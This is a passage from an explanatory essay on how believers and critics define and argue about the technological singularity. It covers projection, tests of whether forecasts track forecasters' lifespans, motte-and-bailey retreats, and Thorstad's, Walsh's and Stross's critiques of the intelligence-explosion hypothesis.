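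These disputes are narrower than those about the singularity. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are nearly always talking about what AI systems can do, and they can compare results on the same tests. With "singularity", one person may be talking about the economy and another about the limits of prediction. Even so, "AGI" has taken on an economic meaning at least once. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied the term to about $100 billion in profits. Parts of their partnership depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that it had.

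## How believers read their own expectations into the idea

OpenAI and Microsoft both had a financial stake in the meaning of "AGI". People can also have a stake in the meaning of "the singularity", though it is more often emotional. Critics accuse believers of projection, which means filling a vague idea with what they already hoped, feared or thought, then mistaking the result for a discovery about the future.

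The charge combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Commitments: people's earlier beliefs and interests determine how they define the singularity.
- Convenience: people change the definition when the old one causes them trouble.
- Wishes: hopes and fears determine whether people believe in a singularity and when they expect it.

An economist might define the singularity by economic growth out of professional habit, for example, without wishing for it or ever changing the definition.

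### What adherents have admitted

Some of the frankest statements that believers read their own expectations into the singularity come from people who expected one. In *Hear that?*, Dvorsky (2011) assured readers that one was coming. He also wrote that there were nearly as many definitions of it as people willing to discuss it, and called the concept a "sounding board for our various hopes and fears".

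The comments below his article illustrate the point. One reader said the singularity was already here, and in the next sentence advertised their company's machine-learning kit. Another saw a nightmare of mechanised bureaucracy and thought it made revolution more essential. A third looked forward to biological upgrades and "a fabulous future", and a fourth dismissed the movement as an escapist cult. They had all read the same article, though we can't tell what any of them believed beforehand.

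The discussion of Vinge's essay that Hanson organised in 1998 contains similar admissions. In it, the writer Damien Broderick quoted Sandberg, who worried most about a version of the singularity he called the "Transcension", in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable. Sandberg worried because this version was the most overwhelming, and he thought it was easy to see as destiny and left many people feeling helpless.

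Max More, a philosopher who wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, wrote in the same discussion that the idea contained "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". (Millenarians expect a perfect age to follow the present one.) He thought this appeal was a reason to examine the idea critically. More said he looked forward to becoming a superintelligence himself, but this strong wish did not lead him to believe in the singularity. He ended up rejecting it and predicting a slower "surge".

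The novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of "transcendental dreams", and declared it highly likely because "The alternative is simply too awful to accept." He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save civilisation. Even if he was right that the only possible outcomes are a singularity and ruin, a 60% chance of ruin would leave a 40% chance of a singularity, however awful ruin would be. Brin may have been half joking, but this is the clearest example in the discussion of someone giving a wish as a reason for a prediction.

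### Whether definitions follow earlier commitments

The 1998 contributors also tended to find their own interests in the singularity. Brin had just written a book on openness and mutual accountability, and argued that a singularity would need a society held together by mutual respect. Alexander Chislenko was designing an economy of software agents and hoped for a future like a free market of minds. The physicist Nielsen wrote about the limits physics and computer science would place on a superintelligence.

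The pattern also fits More. The transhumanist writer Hughes describes More's Extropy Institute as neoliberal, and More expected superintelligences to need money and trading partners. He remarked that computer scientists find it easier than economists to believe in an overnight transformation.

Projection could explain this, but so could expertise. Nielsen wrote about physics because he knew some, and his points about relativity would be just as good coming from someone outside the field. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to record people's views before they encountered the idea, then check whether they kept their definitions when evidence from their own field contradicted them. The 1998 discussion is too small for this, and its contributors were volunteers.

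Scholars of religion have looked for older, less conscious commitments. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, trace what they call Apocalyptic AI to Moravec and Kurzweil, and find in it the same structure as in ancient Jewish and Christian texts about the end of the world. Believers divide the universe into mind and body, and feel trapped in a body that learns slowly and dies. They expect a glorious new world of computation to end this condition, and expect to enter it by uploading their minds into machines. They also expect technology to create a paradise on Earth before it replaces biological life, which parallels the thousand-year reign of Jesus before the New Jerusalem.

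The parallels are close, but they apply to only part of the subject. Neither Good's argument about machines that design machines nor Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity involves uploading or escape from the body. Structural similarity is also easier to find than influence. To show that Kurzweil's religious background shaped his forecasts, a historian would need evidence about Kurzweil, such as letters or early drafts, as well as a comparison of texts. In the same symposium, Syed Mustafa Ali objects that Geraci's account leaves out the history of race and colonialism, so scholars who agree that the idea has older roots still disagree about what they are.

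Studies of believers' politics find more than one set of commitments. In *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, Taillandier (2021) studied mainly American transhumanist writing since the 1960s and found three visions of a posthuman future, which she calls Promethean, spontaneous and scalar. They depend on partly conflicting liberal ideas about what drives history: individuals with unlimited freedom to remake themselves, markets that organise knowledge, and rational calculation that adds up everyone's interests over the long term. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* sorts transhumanist visions into libertarian, liberal and conservative kinds. The conservative kind aims to protect intelligence and civilisation from catastrophe.

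Hughes reports that European transhumanists, partly in reaction to the free-market views of More's group, founded a broader association in the late 1990s that included social democrats. More's own philosophy also changed from libertarian to liberal, according to *On Max More’s Extropianism*.

People with different politics imagined different futures, so the claim about commitments is plausible as a description of transhumanism. It is weaker as a claim about how people define the singularity. Many transhumanists care more about long life or enhancement than about any singularity, and someone who wants free markets after the singularity can define it in the same words as a social democrat.

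### Whether definitions change when it suits people

Dvorsky changes what he means by "singularity" several times in about a thousand words, as is convenient. He first says it is at best a "social event horizon", beyond which prediction becomes difficult or impossible. He then sides with Good and calls it an intelligence explosion. He lists machines that play chess, *Jeopardy!* and billiards as evidence that the explosion is beginning, and says such specialised systems will together exceed all human capacities. But people built those machines, and none of the machines designed a better one, so they are not evidence of Good's feedback process. At the end he returns to unpredictability, saying nobody knows whether the results will be good or catastrophic, which is "why it's called the Singularity".

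Each change makes the claim easier to defend. The chess computer is evidence that machines are improving, the reference to Good makes the improvement sound explosive, and the appeal to unpredictability means Dvorsky doesn't have to describe the result. There is no sign that he did this on purpose, and he may have thought of the three meanings as aspects of one event, as Vinge did.

Chislenko noticed a similar change across the whole field. People first got excited about population, which was following a hyperbola. When that growth slowed, they plotted energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He suggested that people pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, and forget that they were once just as excited about something else. The change of subject doesn't show that anyone in the field was being evasive, because von Foerster focused on population and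 Kurzweil, in a later decade, on computing. It would be a serious criticism of anyone who switched from one curve to the next as each failed.

People also change their definitions because they have learned something. Vinge, for example, openly retreated to a milder claim about unpredictability when Hanson pressed him. A writer who changed definitions for convenience would use the mild version to answer critics and return to the strong one among friends, without telling either group about the switch.

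Yudkowsky's change of mind is more surprising. In his contribution to the 1998 discussion, he warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He listed as a fact that a singularity happens to every intelligent species that survives long enough, although humans have never observed another such species. He called the singularity good because he thought superintelligent beings would be better at working out what is good and more likely to act on it. Yet he dismissed the question of what life would be like afterwards as meaningless. The essay mixes runaway feedback, accelerating progress and an unknowable future. In 2007, Yudkowsky separated these ideas into three schools and complained about this kind of mixing.

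His hopes changed more than his definition between the two essays. He helped found the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about sooner, but he soon began to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be benevolent, and turned to working out how to make it so. In 1998 he had written that runaway positive feedback defines the singularity, and in 2007 he still placed himself in the school that emphasises feedback. If his wishes had determined his definition, it should have changed when he stopped trusting superintelligence to be good.

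The AI executives who announced a singularity in 2025 and 2026 are easier to suspect, because the meanings they used suit their businesses. An AI company benefits if investors think a historic change has begun, but not if they think nobody can foresee or control what follows. Altman's "gentle singularity" includes the historic change but leaves out most of the unpredictability. The Collisons cited their own customers' growth among their evidence that the singularity had begun. Clark's case is less clear, since telling finance officials that people are struggling to keep up with AI could bring investment, regulation or both.

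But a statement that suits the speaker can also be sincere. People who run AI companies see systems before the public does, and they might talk about a singularity because of what they have seen. A fairer test would compare what the same executive tells investors, regulators and judges. If the executive says the singularity has begun whenever that helps to raise money, and says it is decades away whenever an earlier date might create legal duties, convenience would be the better explanation. Without that comparison, the evidence about the executives is anecdotal.

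### The forecast-date test

The claim that people believe in the singularity because they want to escape death has been properly tested. If it is true, they should predict a date for the singularity just before they would otherwise die.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, suggested in a 1993 talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" that believers' own expectations shape their predictions. She compared public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers with the years in which the predictors would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. Maes did not keep the data, so nobody can check this.

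In *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007), Kevin Kelly turned the suspicion into a law that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly gathered all the singularity forecasts he could find, and about half fit the law if he assumed that everyone would live to 100. This is weak support, since that assumption gives a 40-year-old a sixty-year window. Kelly, who admitted that he too hoped to live forever, also offered an explanation unrelated to fear of death. He suggested that people find it hard to imagine the world after they are gone, so they set their forecasts in the part of the future they can picture.

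*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had found. Of these, 95 gave some indication of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. The predictor's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 predictions. If the law held in its strongest form, the predicted date would nearly coincide with the predictor's expected year of death.

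The predicted date and the person's expected death came within five years of each other in only 12 of the 55 cases, or 22%. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and the thirty years after each person's expected death, about ten would have come that close by chance. So there were hardly more matches than one would expect if people's predictions had nothing to do with when they expected to die.

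The LessWrong post *AI timeline predictions*, an earlier version of the analysis, assumed that people would live to 80 and found 6 matches among 37 predictions. Sotala also checked the looser form of the law, which requires only that AI arrive before the predictor dies. He found that 31 of 65 predictions fit, or 19 of 46 when he counted each person once. However, the 65 included some by people of unknown age whose dates were so late that they would obviously be dead by then. He had no similar way to include people of unknown age who gave early dates, so these figures probably understate how many people expected to see AI.

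AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a later check on the same collection. If everyone expected AI to arrive when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, so age and waiting time would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

AI Impacts points out that these results are limited because human-level AI would not by itself save anyone's life. Mind uploading or a singularity might, so wishful thinking could affect their predicted dates more. Kurzweil is the obvious example. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his forecast that by 2029, when he will be 81, medicine will give diligent people back a year of life for every year that passes, and more after that. He said that dying sooner "would be a setback", though robots might still reconstruct him from his belongings. This fits Maes's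 suspicion very well, but he is a single example that critics chose because he fits it.

### Twenty years away

The collection did show that forecasters most often put AI about 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year of the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala mention that forecasters may favor this range because they get credit for working on something important but will have retired before anyone can check the date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) still lists this "moving horizon" among the known biases, but warns that the evidence comes from limited data.

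Armstrong and Sotala's best-known conclusion, that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they thought a column in their spreadsheet showed whether the predictor was an expert, when it recorded whether the prediction relied on expert authority. Kurzweil and Good were among those who appeared in both groups. When AI Impacts sorted an edited version of the data by occupation, the groups' predictions looked quite different.

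| Group | Expected AI in 10–25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people with the most invested in AGI expected it soonest, as the claim about wishes predicts. But people who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so the belief may have come before the investment. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* describes this kind of selection as a worse problem than any tendency to predict AI within one's own lifetime. The researchers might also just know more. The table can't separate these explanations, and some of the groups are very small.

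Some predictions have been too late, which counts against wishful thinking, at least among AI researchers in general. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. It could do so by 2024 at the latest. Wishful thinking should have led people who wanted the technology to predict it too early.

### Projection by critics

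Critics also fill the word with their own expectations. In his 2007 essay, Yudkowsky described a "fourth meaning" of the singularity, which he called apocalyptism. Critics who hold this view say the singularity must be "geek religion" because a group of crazy nerds thinks some huge, unspecified nerd thing is about to happen. He complained that people reinvented this meaning after reading a blog post about a newspaper article, without encountering any of the three schools' arguments.

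His complaint is fair for some critics. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, defines the singularity as a point at which human and machine intelligence merge in an "irreversible but benevolent co-evolution", and names Vinge among those who developed the vision. This definition makes a good outcome part of the concept, whereas Vinge wrote in his 1993 essay that the human era would end and discussed how people might survive. Grba then describes the idea as a vehicle for "infantile fantasies of omnipotence and immortality", a charge that is more plausible if the singularity is benevolent by definition. Ugar similarly calls the discussion utopian, although many participants fear superintelligence.

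Vinge had anticipated this. In a 1995 interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, he said, "All sorts of apocalyptic visions are floating around, but mine is very narrow." He claimed only that if people made machines as smart as themselves, smarter ones would probably follow soon.

Some versions of the charge leave believers no way to answer it. Geraci and Robinson summarise an argument by the anthropologist Beth Singler that anxiety underlies both the hope and the despair in apocalyptic visions of AI. This may well be true of many people. But if anxiety explains both longing for superintelligence and dreading it, a critic could use it to explain nearly any strong opinion. The date test was more useful because it could have shown the charge to be wrong.

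### What a motive can show

Even if critics proved that a believer's only motive was fear of death, that would not make the belief false. The doctors who campaigned to eradicate smallpox badly wanted to save lives, and they succeeded in 1980 because the vaccine worked. Similarly, whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier to find does not depend on whether anyone hopes it will.

A person's motives matter more when their judgement is the main evidence. Anyone can check Chalmers's premises without knowing how he feels about dying. But when an executive says, from experience inside a company, that the singularity has begun, listeners have to decide how far to trust the executive, whose financial interest is a good reason for caution. Armstrong and Sotala found that many forecasts that gave dates also relied on the predictor's judgement, with little more than feelings to support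 it.

Fear can also be reasonable. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks whether worry about the singularity is just a story about fictional AI that grew out of human fears. It concludes that discussing the singularity is justified even if it is very unlikely, because its impact would be so great. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, and being afraid of fire doesn't make that unreasonable.

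### How vagueness helps

Grba writes that the vagueness of terms like "singularity" "opens the space for unfounded claims". A psychology experiment that Bertram Forer reported in 1949 shows how. He gave 39 students the same character sketch, which each believed was written about them. The sketch was full of remarks that could apply to almost anyone, but the students supplied the details that made it seem personal and rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5 on average.

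"The singularity is coming" leaves at least as much to fill in, including what will change, how fast, and whether the change will be pleasant. But people can fill these gaps without wishful thinking, by assuming the first meaning of "singularity" they learned.

People's expectations also affect their answers when the question is precise. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores on specific tests. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers and found that those from Asia expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks much sooner than those from North America did. The wording of the question also made a large difference. Respondents gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years,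 but put the automation of all human jobs 120 years away, although a machine that was better at every task could presumably do every job. Differences like these could easily hide a small effect of people's wishes on their forecasts.

An experiment could measure how much the vagueness of "the singularity" adds to projection. Researchers would ask people how much they hope for or fear advanced AI. They would then ask half of them when they expect "the singularity", and the other half when they expect the world economy to grow by 20% in one year. If hopes and fears predicted the dates much better in the first group, the vague word would be making projection worse. If they predicted the dates equally well in both groups, a clearer definition would do little to prevent projection.

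## How a critic can fairly target one version

Suppose a critic shows that progress in computer chips has slowed, and concludes that there will be no singularity. A believer can reply that the singularity is about machines that design better machines, not about chips. If the critic then argues that each improvement in AI makes the next one harder to find, the believer can say that "singularity" only means a future too strange to predict. Each reply may be sincere, but the critic never learns what evidence would count against the believer's claim.

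### Retreating to a safer claim

In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named a pattern of this kind after a medieval castle, where people lived and worked in a pleasant but poorly defended yard, the bailey, and retreated during attacks to a cramped tower on a mound, the motte. In a motte-and-bailey argument, someone makes an ambitious claim, defends only a modest one when challenged, and returns to the ambitious claim once the critic has gone. Shackel was writing about postmodernist theory, but the pattern is easy to apply to the singularity. The bailey might be that superhuman machines will remake the world by 2045, and the motte that technology is advancing quickly and often surprises people. Evidence for the modest claim, which hardly anyone denies, does little to support the ambitious one.

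To prove the charge, a critic has to show the same person making the ambitious claim, giving it up under pressure and then making it again. A change of definition is not enough. Vinge retreated to a milder claim in 1998, but he did so openly. If one person defends smooth exponential growth and another defends a runaway, neither has retreated.

Asking for odds makes such a retreat harder, because someone who has named a quantity, a year and a probability can't easily change the claim's meaning later. One reader of the forum post *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research* asked its author for the lowest plausible chance of GDP growth above 10% in 2029, and how much the author would bet at those odds. The reader wanted to separate what the author believed from what was "just sensationalised".

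### Refuting an easier version

Critics make the opposite mistake when they refute a weak or fictional version and conclude that the whole idea has failed. Eden complains that they often attack the plots of films, such as *The Terminator*, in which a malevolent machine sends robots to hunt people down, and *The Matrix*, in which machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden also accuses some critics of attributing film plots to writers who had expressly rejected them. Most serious writers on the dangers of AI reject these scenarios. They worry that a machine with a badly chosen goal could harm people who were in its way without hating them, so an argument that machines will never hate anyone doesn't address their concern.

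A critic can fairly target the film version if many people believe it, as long as the critic doesn't present it as Good's or Vinge's.

In a 2018 essay reprinted in *AI and the Singularity* (Logan and Braga, 2020), the computer scientist Alexey Potapov blames both believers and critics for reifying the singularity, which means treating a loose abstraction as if it were a definite thing. He says people start with the imprecise idea that progress is accelerating towards some limit, then attach forecasts to it, such as uploaded minds or a god-like machine. By the time critics attack these forecasts, both sides treat them as part of the original idea. Potapov says that believers assert all their beliefs and desires at once, as if these supported one another, while critics look for the weakest and assume that refuting it refutes the rest.

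The collection's editors define the singularity as the notion that AI-based computers can exceed human intelligence, and reject it because human intelligence also involves curiosity, intuition, emotion and humour. Potapov, in the same collection, defines the singularity as a series of Turchin's metasystem transitions, in which new levels of control appear faster and faster. Superhuman AI is only one possible cause of such a series, and genetic engineering that produced cleverer geneticists would be another. So even if the editors are right about computers, they have not refuted Potapov's version.

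But Potapov's version is hard to attack for a less creditable reason. He says that objections to particular scenarios don't count against the general concept, and he allows that people equipped with computers may already be a superintelligence. He does predict that the next transition will produce a system whose complexity doubles in less than half a year and which surpasses all existing systems within a few decades. That could prove false, but testing it would require a common measure of complexity for brains, computers and cultures. He mentions counts of neurons and transistors, but these are different units.

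### What both sides owe each other

A critic can avoid attacking a film plot, and make it harder for a defender to retreat, by meeting four requirements:

1. Name a version of the singularity and someone who holds it.
2. State it precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
3. Answer the best argument for it.
4. Draw a conclusion about that version only.

It is hard to state a version of the singularity precisely. In *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)* (2018), the computer scientist Vic Grout points out that most definitions mix up a process with a result. A process definition lists the developments that will bring about the singularity, while a result definition gives a test for whether it has happened. If a critic shows that one process can't work, another might still produce the same result. Grout himself proposes a process definition that doesn't mention intelligence,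 in which machines fully automate both the design and the production of their successors.

Finding the best argument also takes effort, because the people who answer a critic may not be the most capable defenders. In 2017 François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He then asked on Twitter whether an essay is confirmed as right when the only opposition to it is bad arguments and insults, or whether this only shows what kind of people argue online. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) quotes his question.

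Chollet's title also sets a very high standard, because showing that something is impossible means ruling out every way it could happen. Showing that an argument for it fails is much easier. Haggstrom (2013), a Swedish mathematician, did the easier task in his reply to another mathematician, David Sumpter, who had claimed that an intelligence explosion was not a scientific topic and was very unlikely. Haggstrom noted that neither claim implies the other and addressed them separately. He was agnostic about whether an explosion was likely, and tried to show only that Sumpter's argument failed.

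Defenders have a matching duty to say what they are not claiming. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon do this in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter in the 2012 collection that Eden co-edited. They argue that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that an intelligence explosion would follow. Before making this argument, they say they are not assuming that chips will go on improving at the old rate, that faster hardware means faster thought, that progress is exponential rather than S-shaped, or that it will speed up at all. They also don't assume that intelligent machines will be conscious, or that conventional computers can run them.

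They also refuse to tell detailed stories about the future, because a story with many likely steps can still be unlikely. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has only a 35% chance. They argue instead that several different paths lead to an intelligence explosion. If there are three independent paths, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 49%. If a critic shows that one path cannot work, the chance falls to 36%, which is a good reason to be less confident but does not refute the claim.

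### Thorstad's case against sustained rapid growth

Thorstad meets most of these requirements. He names Good, Chalmers and Bostrom among the defenders of the hypothesis he attacks, and states it in three parts: the general intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate, the growth will keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, and the result will be a break in history, after which machines far more intelligent than people control humanity's future. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that AI may approach the human level. He also sets aside weaker economic claims, which he thinks deserve serious consideration.

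The claim depends heavily on the word "sustained." If intelligence grew 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, which is too slow for an explosion. In one of Bostrom's models, the same increase takes 17.9 months, and intelligence goes to infinity at 18 months. Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth of this kind will happen.

He begins with the burden of proof. Extraordinary claims, meaning those with a low initial probability, need extraordinary evidence. If the hypothesis starts with a 1% chance of being true, evidence ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false raises that chance to only about 9%. The rule is sound, but people who expect feedback between intelligent machines won't accept such a low starting probability.

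His second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the least wary fish bite first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad thinks AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than from who works on them. This shows that progress needs more and more research effort. Whether progress slows down depends on whether the number of AI researchers grows even faster than the effort needed. Most published estimates of the returns to AI research slightly favour acceleration, with wide margins of error.

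The third reason is bottlenecks. If a share p of a task becomes s times as fast and the rest does not change, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. With p at 0.9, making that part ten times as fast makes the whole about 5.3 times as fast, and no improvement to it can ever push the total past ten. This would prevent growth through many orders of magnitude unless someone also found a way to speed up the remaining tenth. But research that ran ten times as fast would still fit a decade of progress into a year, which some writers would call an intelligence explosion.

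The fourth objection is that physical limits must eventually slow growth. Packing more transistors onto a chip produces more heat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom. But this counts against superintelligence only if the limits take effect before machines are far more intelligent than people, and we can't tell from the physics of transistors whether they will.

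The fifth reason is that better hardware may bring much smaller gains in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil that found exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance.

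That result depends partly on the units. The study measures chess strength by Elo rating, and each gain of 400 points multiplies the ratio of points won to points lost against the same opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad invited defenders to supply performance measures that show consistent exponential growth, and said that nobody had yet offered a plausible one. METR's later measure of task length, which doubles every few months, is a reasonable candidate, though it covers mainly software tasks. Exponential growth also falls short of the hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's model.

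### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then turns to the two philosophers he considers the leading defenders. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by contrasting Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when discoveries were easiest, so it can't show that large returns will continue. He also accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design machines, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed what he did. The first objection is more damaging, because Chalmers can answer the second by restating his argument in terms of design ability alone.

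Bostrom defines a system's "recalcitrance" as the effort needed for each unit of improvement. An intelligence explosion requires high effort and low recalcitrance. Thorstad sorts Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. One group is plausible but proves little. For example, engineers could improve the first brain emulation quickly, or let an AI read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that library and is not superintelligent. Another group, which includes the suggestion that one clever software insight might be enough, only restates the hope that recalcitrance will be low.

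Thorstad argues that the third group relies on a misreading of history. Bostrom supposes that AI doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which would mean that recalcitrance fell as capacity rose. But the research effort behind each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

Thorstad is right about the effort, but his conclusion doesn't follow from that alone. Bostrom's equation uses the effort per unit of improvement, not per doubling. Capacity doubled about 21 times over those years, so the last doubling added roughly one million times as many transistors as the first, for eighteen times the effort. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 58,000. If intelligence rose in proportion to transistors, Bostrom's model would still give hyperbolic growth with the corrected figures, only slightly weaker than he supposed.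 If each doubling of transistors adds the same fixed amount of intelligence, recalcitrance has risen and there is no explosion. The outcome therefore depends on how intelligence relates to hardware, which is Thorstad's fifth reason.

He concludes that nobody should yet have much confidence in the hypothesis, which fits his arguments well. Elsewhere he makes the stronger claim that its falsity should be uncontroversial. Weak arguments for a hypothesis leave it improbable only if it was improbable to begin with, so the stronger claim depends heavily on his point about extraordinary claims.

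Even if Thorstad's critique succeeds completely, machines could still become superintelligent over a century or two. The economy could still jump to a faster growth rate, as Hanson expects, and forecasts could still fail. Thorstad acknowledges that some arguments for catastrophic AI risk also survive, because they don't rely on the claim he attacks. But he thinks those arguments need more support, since slower progress would give people longer to react.

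### Walsh's doubts about a runaway

The computer scientist Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues against a similar process. He defines the singularity as the point when people build a machine that can redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and quickly exceeds theirs by orders of magnitude. He thinks this is improbable, but he still predicts its most famous result, superhuman AI, within 30 or 40 years, though people might have to program it "painfully" themselves. Calling him a singularity sceptic would therefore mislead anyone who uses "singularity" to mean superintelligence.

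In one of his six arguments, Walsh uses Vinge's example of a dog that thinks fast but still would not play chess. This argument counts against people who infer intelligence from processor speed, but not against Vinge or Chalmers, who also reject that inference.

Walsh next asks why the human level should be a tipping point, since it is only one stretch of a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. In Good's argument, the human level matters because people design the machines. Walsh replies that this assumes people are clever enough to build a machine that could start the process. He is right that this assumption needs an argument. But he also predicts that people will build superhuman AI, so he can doubt only whether such a machine could take over the work of improving itself.

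In an argument he rates among the strongest, he distinguishes being good at a task from being able to get better at learning tasks. He observed in 2016 that neural networks had become excellent at recognising speech, but that this had not helped them improve the algorithms that trained them. People had made every such improvement. The distinction is still valid, but the example is out of date. By late 2026, AI systems were doing a considerable share of the research tasks at AI companies, although people still supplied the central ideas.

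Two more arguments overlap with Thorstad's. Gains may shrink from one generation to the next, or the problems may get harder as fast as the machines improve, an effect that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the "complexity brake". Intelligence may also have a natural limit. Walsh compares this to the limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain, which seems to be between 100 and 250. He concedes that people are probably not at the limit of intelligence, but sees little reason to assume it is far above them.

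Walsh's last argument comes from the theory of computation. Suppose a delivery company finds the best route by checking every possible order of its stops. Going from 20 stops to 21 takes 21 times as much work, so if computing power doubles every two years, the company must wait almost nine years to add a single stop. There are also problems that no computer can solve, however fast. But Walsh admits that good shortcuts often work in practice, and a machine could be far more intelligent than people without solving problems that nobody can solve.

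Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2018) answers all six arguments and reaches "similar conclusions", but gives more weight to the possibility that a singularity will happen. Both authors think a singularity is possible and disagree only about how likely it is, even though their titles seem to contradict each other.

### Stross and the machines nobody wants

The novelist Charles Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011) to correct readers who took him for a believer because of his fiction about it. He admits that he can't prove there will be no "hard take-off", in which a human-equivalent AI rapidly makes itself godlike, but he thinks it unlikely, mainly because nobody has a use for such a machine. People want a car to drive them around without arguing about the destination. Making conscious software would also raise troubling moral questions, such as whether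 switching it off is murder. He expects helpful machines with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

Stross's second argument is that uploading human minds would cause fierce religious conflict, and that minds shaped by life in a body would cope badly without one. His third is about the theory that people already live in a computer simulation, which he says nobody can disprove. That theory is not a version of the singularity, so only his first two arguments bear on the essay's title.

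Stross's argument about AI depends on nearly everyone wanting the same thing, but one of his readers replied that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could. Stross also assumes that a machine must have its own ambitions before it improves itself. He imagines an AI that treats its user's needs as its own, and says it would not raise its own intelligence. But the user might ask it to, and AI companies already routinely assign their models to AI research, which the models can do without any ambition.

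Dvorsky called the essay "astonishingly unconvincing" but said he did not intend to write a full rebuttal. He does answer its point about the lack of demand for human-like machines. This doesn't matter to his version of the singularity, because he expects narrow "super-expert systems" that exceed human abilities without being conscious or thinking as people do. Stross and Dvorsky therefore predict rather similar machines, but disagree about how powerful they will be and whether people will keep control of them.

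Hanson (2011) gives a better reply in *Stross on Singularity*. He had just published his own doubts about self-improving AI, so he had no interest in protecting the idea. He thought that most thoughtful believers would accept much of Stross's essay. He agreed that people would design AI to be helpful and to lack human failings, but thought this had little bearing on when AI will arrive, how fast it will improve, whether one project will pull ahead of the rest, or how fast the economy will grow.

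If Stross is right about everything, there will be no AI with a human-like will and no rush to upload minds. An intelligence explosion among obedient tools could still happen, and so could very fast economic growth. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) made his target even less clear when it described the singularity as a break with history caused by tying human intelligence and consciousness to machines. That description fits his second argument much better than his first.

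### When one objection reaches several versions

If several versions depend on the same claim, a critic can refute them all by showing that the claim is false. The table gives four examples.

| Suppose a critic shows that | This refutes | These survive |
|---|---|---|
| No physical quantity can become infinite | Infinite progress | All the other meanings |
| No mind can be much more intelligent than people | Superintelligence, Good's intelligence explosion, Vinge's prediction horizon | Kurzweil's rapid change, Hanson's jump in growth |
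| Software improvements get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply | A runaway driven by software alone | Slow superintelligence, a runaway that includes chips and factories |
| Machines can never replace the economy's scarce inputs | Nordhaus's economic singularity | Superintelligence, an intelligence explosion in software |

The critic must check that each version requires the shared premise, not just that its defenders cite it as evidence. Kurzweil uses past growth curves to predict when the singularity will happen, so an objection to those curves undermines his forecasts. The objection doesn't affect Chalmers's argument, because he doesn't use them. The 2023 trilemma wrongly treated doubts about exponential trends as doubts about every serious version.

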